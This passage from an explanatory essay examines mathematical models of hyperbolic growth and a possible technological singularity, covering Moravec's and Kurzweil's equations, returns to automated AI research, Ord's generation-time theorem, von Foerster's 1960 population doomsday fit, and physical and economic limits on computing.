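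In this example, growth in computing capacity does not cause faster growth. Engineers never work faster, and buyers could have raised their budgets because of a fashion or a war. The forecast for year 21 fails whether spending keeps doubling every year after year 18 or levels off. If it keeps doubling, the total grows exponentially, doubling every nine months. If it levels off, the doubling time immediately returns to three years.

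Total computing capacity can also grow faster than exponentially when a small, fast-growing part overtakes a large, slow-growing one. Suppose the world has 100 units of ordinary computing capacity, which doubles every three years, and one unit of AI capacity, which doubles every year. The total grows from 101 to 208 units in the first three years, a factor of 2.1, and then by factors of 2.2, 2.8, 4.3 and 6.3 in the next four three-year periods. Both parts grow exponentially, but the total's growth rate rises until AI makes up nearly all of it, when the factor settles at 8. The world's total computing capacity could grow this way during a boom in AI hardware.

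It therefore makes sense to run the procedure twice, on spending and on computation per dollar, though the two may still affect each other. According to Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, so a surge in orders should make chips cheaper sooner. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that Wright's law and a steady exponential fall in cost perform almost equally well on past data, because production has tended to grow exponentially, and while it does, the two laws give the same curve.

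If chip production starts growing faster, Wright's law predicts that computation per dollar will also grow faster, while a simple exponential in time predicts no change in its growth rate. The three-year doubling of computation per dollar during the AI boom gives Wright's law no obvious support, although six years is a short record and hardware prices include sellers' profits. During a shortage, sellers may keep prices high even while manufacturing costs fall quickly, so testing Wright's law on chips requires data on costs as well as prices.

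## What feedback would turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth

People did most of the work behind the growth measured so far. If a steady number of engineers find improvements at a steady rate, and each improvement multiplies a machine's speed by about the same factor, speed per machine grows exponentially. That growth has no singularity, because faster machines don't make engineers think faster. It becomes hyperbolic only if faster computers shorten the time it takes to speed them up further.

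### Doublings that speed each other up

Ray Solomonoff gave the simplest argument for such a feedback in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, popularised it in 1996. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it "Solomonoff's law" and quotes Yudkowsky's version. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work. Once AI systems can do this research as well as people, the next doubling still takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the next in six months:

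2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, because of an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

This is the case r = 2 in dA/dt = kA^r, because the relative growth rate rises in proportion to speed. The smooth curve for r = 2 reaches infinity in 2.9 years instead of four because its researchers benefit from every small gain immediately, while Solomonoff's have to wait for each doubling to finish.

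The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord objects that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doubling times are 2, 1.5, 1.125, … years, which add up to eight years. If each takes twice as much work, researchers who are twice as fast still need two years for every doubling. If the work grows any faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last. So AI researchers can do all the work, at ever higher speeds, and still produce only exponential growth.

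### Moravec's three cases

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, turned the idea into equations. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

If people do all the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1, in units chosen to avoid constants. Knowledge grows as W = t and speed as V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law.

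If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Replacing V with exp(W) and collecting the W's on one side gives dW/exp(W) = dt, and the solution is

V = −1/t

Here t is negative and rises to zero, where the speed becomes infinite. Growth is now hyperbolic rather than exponential, although the link between knowledge and speed is the same as before.

Moravec considered a mixture more realistic. People keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

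V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0, exp(−t) is so large that subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, and V is almost exactly exp(t), the Moore's law growth that people would produce working alone. Close to t = 0, exp(−t) is about 1 − t, and V is almost exactly −1/t. Speed therefore grows exponentially while computers contribute little, then hyperbolically. When the computers' contribution equals the people's, the singularity is one doubling time away, measured at the earlier exponential rate. A long record of exponential growth is therefore as consistent with this mixture as with people working alone.

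The weak point is the assumption that V = exp(W), which Moravec himself calls "surely too optimistic". He was thinking of independent innovations whose gains multiply. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of components, and a better circuit might fit twice as many components into the same space. Together these would improve performance eightfold. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge takes computation.

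Moravec therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Even V = exp(√W) leads to a singularity, and he found that growth slows to an exponential only when speed is proportional to knowledge. He then supposed that both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. Total installed capacity is then W², and with people still contributing, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

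If capacity is W^p and computers do all the research, the returns exponent is 2 − 1/p. This is 1 when p is 1, 1.5 when p is 2, and approaches 2 as p increases. Moravec could not solve the cases between p = 1 and p = 2 in 1999, but his later work with exponents just above 1 showed that any p above 1 is enough for hyperbolic growth.

### Kurzweil's objection

Kurzweil and Moravec debated these equations between 1999 and 2003. Kurzweil attacked the other half of the loop, the assumption that twice as much computation produces knowledge twice as fast. In his view, exponential gains in computation often yield only linear gains in knowledge. To build that into Moravec's mixed case, we can replace 1 + V with 1 + log V. The result for speed is

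dV/dt = V(1 + log V)

Kurzweil argued for a growth law that he wrote as dk/dt = k(1 + log k). It produces double-exponential growth but no singularity.

Ord gives another justification for a law of this kind and credits Kurzweil with the same reasoning. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to log A. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A.

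Kurzweil's cautious premise that knowledge grows with the logarithm of computing capacity has some support, such as the steady rise in chess ratings that Felten describes. But it leads to a double exponential only if knowledge also multiplies speed, a very generous assumption that Moravec had come to consider too optimistic. If capacity grows only as the square of knowledge, then knowledge follows Felten's "barely more than linear" law.

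He also argued that nobody could explain how to get "infinite information processing, from a finite world". A finite world is a good reason to expect hyperbolic growth to end, but his own double exponential has the same problem. If it starts at 1 with an initial doubling time of two years, it passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after 15 years. Both laws must eventually fail in a finite world, which is no reason to prefer either one before then.

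Moravec's conclusion holds under weaker assumptions than his. Suppose knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to V^q, with q well below 1 because of diminishing returns. If V = exp(W), there is a singularity for any positive q. If V = W^p, then dW/dt = W^(pq), and there is a singularity when pq is more than 1. Strong returns in one half of the feedback loop can make up for weak returns in the other, unless the returns in one half are only logarithmic.

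Both men granted that the data could not show which of them was right. Kurzweil thought the long-run record already showed double exponential growth, but the fits by Nagy and colleagues could not show whether that or a hyperbola matched the data better.

### Research with diminishing returns

Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

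dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The other two letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) is the power, at most 1, that allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is ½, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the relative growth rate that a given team can achieve.

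With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Any positive β makes this exponent less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does, at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. On this account, past growth was exponential because research effort grew enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find.

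The feedback enters when AI systems do the research. Let C be the total amount of computation devoted to it, and let A now stand for software efficiency, meaning how much research work a given amount of computation can do. The total labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is constant, the returns exponent r is 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 and growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β.

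| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | singularity, as in Solomonoff's argument |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 | singularity |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | slower than exponential |

In this model, a singularity doesn't require any growth in total installed computing capacity, because the same hardware does more and more useful work. Solomonoff and Moravec were writing about faster hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and leaves out any increase in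 intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, returns are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, and progress should accelerate once better algorithms themselves multiply research effort.

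Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort and concludes that software has probably improved faster than that number has grown. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill whose central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. That range corresponds to a returns exponent of 1.17 to 1.47 if λ is 1, and 1.08 to 1.24 if λ is ½. Both ranges are above 1, but the lower one implies much slower acceleration.

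Chan and colleagues, who include researchers and executives at AI companies, calculate that if the ratio stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 18 months. They stress that the uncertainty in the ratio is substantial.

Extrapolating it is also risky, because companies hired the researchers in the historical record gradually, while automation could add the equivalent of millions in a short time. If millions of researchers duplicate each other's work more than a few thousand do, λ will be lower after automation than before. Limits on working in parallel could then delay a singularity, as the title of Epoch AI's article indicates.

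### Is the loop already strong enough?

The calculation above assumes that AI systems do all the research. At present they do only part of it, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much a better AI system adds to research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI research has reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems could keep speeding up progress even if nobody added more human researchers or computation. The paper describes each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. As in the example with p and q, the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, which has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

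Their loop has three links. The first is the return to research, the ratio λ/β, which they set to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. Their estimate implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The third is how much research effort each added point brings, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

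They therefore calculate how large the last link would need to be. For the loop to sustain itself, a doubling of efficiency must at least double research effort. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to 4.5 points, so each point must increase research effort by at least about 15 percent.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of AI adds only about 48 percent to research effort, and the acceleration fades unless the supply of people and computation from outside keeps growing. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times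 as productive over those 16 points.

The true figure is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on computation for experiments, so making people more productive raises total research effort by less.

The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may now be growing much faster than it was, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The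 finding that the loop is too weak is plausible but far from secure.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that AI research has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a singularity, because the links could weaken later. Suppose training an AI system has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage became infinitely efficient, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

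### Whether software needs more computing capacity

Growth in computing capacity could still matter to the software loop, because some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which T is the amount of training computation, A is the quality of the algorithms, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until someone builds more computers to increase T.

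Testing new algorithms also takes computation. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if the computation needed for these experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones, and nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

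AI can bring hardware into the feedback loop by helping to design better chips, which raises computation per dollar, and by earning money to buy more chips, which raises total installed capacity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

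Several feedback loops can thus produce hyperbolic growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. The software loop has a strength of about 0.56 on the figures used by Cunningham and colleagues, so economic loops would have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If the money went only into computation for training, each added point on the capabilities index would have to raise economic output by about 7 percent. Other uses of the money would lower that requirement, but 7 percent is far above any effect economists have measured. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A strong enough economic loop is more plausible within a single AI company, because its revenue can rise quickly without any visible change in the wider economy.

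The six-year result also depends on the assumption that software research is already fully automatic. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also starts from full automation. It gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the loop through better chips about 65 percent, and the loop through producing more chips about 80 percent. These odds are judgements that rest on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for the simulation.

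### The time each trip round the loop takes

In all the equations so far, improvements feed back instantly. Ord objects that real feedback comes in steps. Someone has to design, manufacture and install a chip before it can help design the next one, and an AI system has to finish training before it can do research. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

If every generation takes the same time, no singularity is possible. Suppose a quantity A starts at 1 and each generation adds A², the increase that gives a hyperbola in continuous time. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but A stays finite at any given date because only a finite number of generations come before it and each adds a finite amount. If the real process moves in yearly steps, the spreadsheet's result, which has no singularity, is correct, and the hyperbola only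 approximates the process.

A singularity therefore requires the generations themselves to get shorter. Ord's theorem states exactly what is needed. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the additions to A have a finite sum, A never exceeds a finite level. If the generation times have a finite sum and the additions add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

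Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee that. If the nth generation takes 1/2^n years, the total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 year. If it takes 1/n years, the generation time also approaches zero, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total, so only a finite number of generations are complete at any given time. A thousand generations take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and a billion take 21.3.

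If the generation times add up to infinity, no amount of growth per generation can produce a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth takes 1/n units of time, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. If the unit is a year, A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years.

Solomonoff's argument passes the test, because his generations take 2, 1 and ½ years and so on. Milder versions pass too. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that computer speed doesn't have to grow exponentially from one generation to the next. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years to design its successor, the generations take 2, ½, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

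Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and is squared every generation, and each generation takes exactly a year. Over four years it grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The first year contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to six, three and then one and a half. These figures resemble Solomonoff's halving times, but each is an average over a whole year, so the quantity is finite at every date.

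### Why a minimum generation time rules out a singularity

If every generation takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number can occur in any period. With a minimum of three months, at most 40 fit in ten years. The generation times then add up to infinity, so the theorem rules out a singularity.

A small fixed delay in each doubling can remove the singularity from Solomonoff's argument. Suppose each doubling also needs six months to build and install the new machines, however fast the existing computers are. The first four doublings then take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years. After four years, when speed would become infinite in the original argument, the machines are four times as fast as at the start. Growth gradually approaches an exponential with a six-month doubling time.

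Ord shows that if every improvement takes at least a fixed time to feed back, the level of technology can't become infinite in a finite time. This holds even if improvements overlap, with one team installing new chips while another finishes an algorithm, making progress smoother. Suppose the delay is three months. The rate of progress over any three months then depends on how advanced the technology was in the three months before. If that level was finite, the rate is finite too, and so is the level three months later. The same reasoning applies to every period that follows.

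The theorem doesn't settle whether generation times have a minimum, which is an empirical question. Ord thinks they are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops he considers take decades (inventing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips), months (improving how an AI system trains) or seconds (rewriting the software tools around it). The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts also change.

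Training is currently an obstacle of this kind. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more, though developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Even if every generation took three months, tripling the efficiency of AI software each time would multiply it by about 10^19 over 40 generations, or ten years, if nothing else limited it. That growth would still be exponential, so it would not produce a singularity.

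## What ends a hyperbolic trend before its date

The best-documented hyperbola whose date has already passed describes human population. Three members of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people in the world, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

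N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. The returns exponent is 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01, so population grew at a speed almost exactly proportional to its own square.

The paper explains this by comparing people with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The flies compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, so the relative growth rate rises with the number of people.

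| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years. In 1987, Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the forecast began to fail in about 1993. These accounts are compatible because the recorded population crossed from above the curve to below it in the mid-1990s.

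The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier. The formula requires it to rise every year, but UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts its actual peak in the early 1960s. So the rate stopped rising within a few years of the paper's publication, but a chart of population didn't show this for three decades because the total began slightly above the curve and was still growing fast.

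When the date arrived, the world had a little over 8 billion people. Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years. Even with the singularity moved to 2032, the latest date that margin allows, the forecast for November 2026 would still have been about 33 billion people.

Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children. Modis thinks rising living standards gave them things they would rather do. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half, or just over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes, although nobody built a worldwide control.

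Rocha, who discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that regulates itself. The jokes in the doomsday paper support this reading. But the paper also calls such a control "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, so it doesn't deserve much credit for foreseeing what happened.

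### What the singularity date marks

A hyperbola can describe a quantity well for centuries, but the description must fail by the date of the singularity, and usually sooner. Modis cites Cesare Marchetti's calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people. The population formula passes a trillion 64 days before its singularity.

The limit on how fast people can reproduce would end the trend long before the limit on space did. If half of all people were women who each had one child a year, and nobody ever died, population would grow by 50 percent a year. Under the formula, population would grow by that much in the twelve months starting three years before its date, and by more in the next twelve. In reality, much smaller changes in family size had ended the trend decades earlier.

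### Fitted dates move with the data

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that the date became more certain as it drew nearer. The earlier example of Charlemagne and Napoleon comes from their paper, where the 300 and 30 years are margins of error, not waiting times as *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* describes them. This precision was of little use because the margin was narrowest just as the law was about to fail.

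Refitting the curve to newer data hasn't settled the date. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko (2025) finds in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that population growth was at first exponential, doubling the population about every 1,440 years, then somewhat faster. It became hyperbolic only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His hyperbola becomes infinite in 2030, when he expects population to peak instead. A peak in 2030 looks early, because the world was still adding about 75 million people a year between 2020 and 2023.

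*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits a hyperbola to population from the year 1000 to 2020 and gets a singularity in 2084, 54 years later than Yakovenko's. The fit forces the curve through the 2020 population, although growth was no longer hyperbolic by then. The stated error of 0.6 years measures how precisely the data determine the date if the hyperbolic law is right, and excludes the much larger risk that the law is wrong.

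The same paper fits two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation. One fit gives a singularity in 2058, plus or minus 18 years, and the other gives 2016, plus or minus 3. The second date had passed before the paper appeared. A fit to world economic output gives 2048. These dates, like those that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing, are too unstable to plan around.

The paper's more basic objection is that the singularities come from treating time as continuous. Its population model has no singularity when run in yearly steps, for the same reason that growth with a fixed generation time has none. The milestone model, run in steps, puts the next two milestones in about 2045 and 2065, so it continues past 2058, the date of its singularity in continuous time.

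That removes the infinity, but the forecasts are still poor. For a population of 8 billion, the stepwise model predicts an increase of 120 million in a year. The paper says this "aligns" with the actual increase of 75 million, but it is 60 percent too high. If we run the 1960 curve in yearly steps, with its returns exponent rounded to 2, it gives about 65 billion people in 2027 and more than a trillion in 2032.

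### How a negligible term takes over

A model with a ceiling needs one more term. The simplest is the logistic equation, which produces the standard S-curve:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M) = kA − (k/M)A²

M is the ceiling. The first term on the right is exponential growth, and the second is the damping. The ratio of damping to growth is A/M, so the damping is negligible while A is far below the ceiling and exactly cancels the growth once A reaches it.

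Suppose a quantity starts at 1, initially doubles every two years, and has a ceiling of one million.

| Year | Without damping | With damping | Damping as share of growth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,729 | 3% |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 511,857 | 51% |
| 50 | 33,554,432 | 971,060 | 97% |

For the first twenty years the two curves differ by at most a tenth of a percent, well within the error of any real measurement. The damping was there from the start, and its share doubled along with the quantity until it mattered, so nothing new happens in year 30. Data from the first two decades therefore give almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

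### Modis, Kurzweil and the chips made since

According to Modis, Kurzweil answers the claim that exponentials turn into S-curves by saying that whenever one technology levels off, another takes over with its own S-curve. Kurzweil expects the whole sequence to flatten too, but only after the singularity. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves has an S-shaped envelope, which may already be bending. In his model, the individual S-curves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards its end, so shrinking product life cycles are a sign that growth is nearing its limit.

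Modis and Kurzweil both made claims about chips that we can now check. In 2012, when Moore expected about three more generations, Modis concluded that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow by less than a factor of eight. He drew an S-curve that levels off by the late 2020s. He reports that Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to reach the end of its S-curve, but before 2020.

Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an 11-fold increase that already exceeds Modis's limit. The company's 2024 design has 208 billion, but it joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Growth was also slower than a doubling every two years, with the count doubling about every 2.9 years from 2012 to 2022. Modis charted Intel's microprocessors, not graphics processors, so this is a rough test, but it still counts against a ceiling as low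 as his.

Kurzweil's version holds up only a little better. Growth has continued, but no successor to the silicon transistor has started a new S-curve. Manufacturers have kept improving silicon transistors, but more slowly than before. The recent estimates of computation per dollar also suggest a slowdown.

Another of Modis's forecasts shows how hard it is to find a ceiling from the curve. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent of the population to a temporary ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. At that ceiling, about 40 percent of the world would have been online, but by 2022 about two thirds of the world was.

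Modis fitted S-curves to world population over two periods and got very different ceilings. Data from 1900 to 2009 give a curve that levels off below 10 billion this century, while data from the year 0 to 2000 give a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He acknowledges an uncertainty of up to 75 percent in the larger number, and suggests that the smaller curve could be one step in a longer series. But then his method can't determine which ceiling matters. He is almost certainly right that growth ends, but an S-curve fitted to the early part of that growth is no better at dating the end than a hyperbola is at dating a singularity.

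### Physical and economic limits on computing

A better way to estimate a ceiling is to identify what would cause it, which depends on the kind of computing capacity that is growing.

A given power supply can support only so much computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The best AI chips of the early 2020s perform roughly a trillion operations per joule. If each operation erases a thousand bits (assumed only to get a rough figure), these chips use about 350,000 times the minimum energy. That leaves room for 18 doublings in efficiency, or 36 years at one every two years. Engineering problems may stop progress well short of that. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

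The speed of light limits how quickly one part of a machine can respond to another. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal can travel at most 6 centimetres during one cycle of a five-gigahertz processor. Adding processors raises the number of calculations but doesn't remove the signal delay, which matters most for work where each step depends on the last.

Power supply may limit total installed capacity much sooner. Suppose capacity doubles every nine months while computation per joule doubles every three years. The power needed then doubles every year. Starting from one gigawatt, it would exceed the world's average electricity output, about 3,500 gigawatts, in less than 12 years. If power then stopped growing, capacity would still double, but only every three years.

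The rising cost of chip factories is an economic limit. By a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, that cost doubles every four years. A factory that costs $20 billion today would cost roughly $100 trillion, the world's entire yearly output, after about 49 years. Investment would stop long before then, when a new factory could no longer earn back its cost. That point depends on how much buyers will pay for computation, rather than on a law of physics.

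Modis argues that demand for more computing power will also run out, just as people stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. The comparison is weak for uses where doubling the computation doubles the work done.

### How much growth a distant ceiling allows

Modis thinks computing power will fall at least 25 factors of ten short of the 10^50 calculations a second that he attributes to Kurzweil, so the ceiling could still be as high as 10^25. Reaching 10^25 from the combined speed of the TOP500 machines in November 2023 would take a 1.4-million-fold increase, or about 41 years of doubling every two years. If greater-than-human intelligence requires some finite amount of computation, a ceiling prevents it only if the ceiling is below that amount.

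With hyperbolic growth, a distant ceiling barely changes the timing either. Take the earlier hyperbola that starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 2.9 years, and give it a ceiling of one million:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/M)

The quantity reaches 1 percent of the ceiling about two hours before the old singularity date and 90 percent about 23 minutes after it. It no longer becomes infinite, but nearly all of the million-fold rise still happens on schedule. An observer would see no slowdown until the final hours.

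World population left its hyperbolic trend because its growth rate stopped rising as the trend required, while the population was still far below a trillion. In computing, the closest counterparts to this limit on growth rate are the time it takes to build a power station or a chip factory and the minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop. These delays can slow growth however far computing capacity is from its ceiling.

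## Whether a surge in computing power is predicted before a singularity

Forecasters disagree about whether growth in computing capacity would speed up before a singularity. Some extend Moore's law and expect the growth rate to stay the same, while others expect computers to take over improving computers and predict a surge, mostly in the last two or three years. In several recent models, the surge is in software, so a chart of hardware would not show it.

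### Forecasts without a sudden rise

If Moore's law continues unchanged, computing capacity plotted over time on a log scale is a straight line both before and after the singularity. The forecast date comes from a threshold, usually the computing capacity of the human brain, and shifts by decades depending on which estimate the forecaster chooses. Nordhaus puts the brain at around 10^18 calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 ran at 93 × 10^15, and speeds were growing by 82 percent a year. He expected supercomputers to reach the threshold by 2017, but at that rate they would have taken until about 2020. The first supercomputer to reach it on the TOP500 list did so in 2022, and the trend does not bend upward there.

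Kurzweil expects the line on the chart to steepen gradually, as a double exponential does. In Jim Gray's estimates, the doubling time fell by about 2.4 percent a year between 1925 and 1970. At that pace, the growth rate takes 28 years to double and 93 years to rise tenfold. Kurzweil also holds that the trend will continue because of machine intelligence. On that view, the main effect of machine intelligence on the chart would be to prevent a slowdown, and that would be hard to tell apart from ordinary progress.

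A pure hyperbola steepens earlier, because its relative growth rate doubles whenever the time left halves. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* extrapolates hyperbolic growth in innovation to a singularity around 2040. Relative growth in 2026, 14 years before that date, should then be twice as fast as in 2012, 28 years before it. Heylighen's model concerns social and technical progress in general, so computing data can't test it directly. Still, if computation per dollar were following a hyperbola toward a 2040 singularity, its doubling time should have halved since 2012, but the recent estimates suggest it has lengthened.

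### How late Moravec's surge comes

In Moravec's mixed model, people improve computers at a steady pace while computers contribute in proportion to their own speed. If t counts up to zero at the singularity, the growth rate is

1/(1 − exp(t))

times the rate that people would achieve alone. One unit of t is the time in which the old trend multiplies capacity by e. For a two-year doubling, that is 2.885 years.

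| Time before the singularity | Growth rate compared with the old one | Doubling time at that moment | Share of research done by computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 years | 1.05 | 1.9 years | 5% |
| 5.8 years | 1.16 | 1.7 years | 14% |
| 2.9 years | 1.58 | 1.3 years | 37% |
| 2.0 years | 2 | 1 year | 50% |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 2.4 months | 90% |

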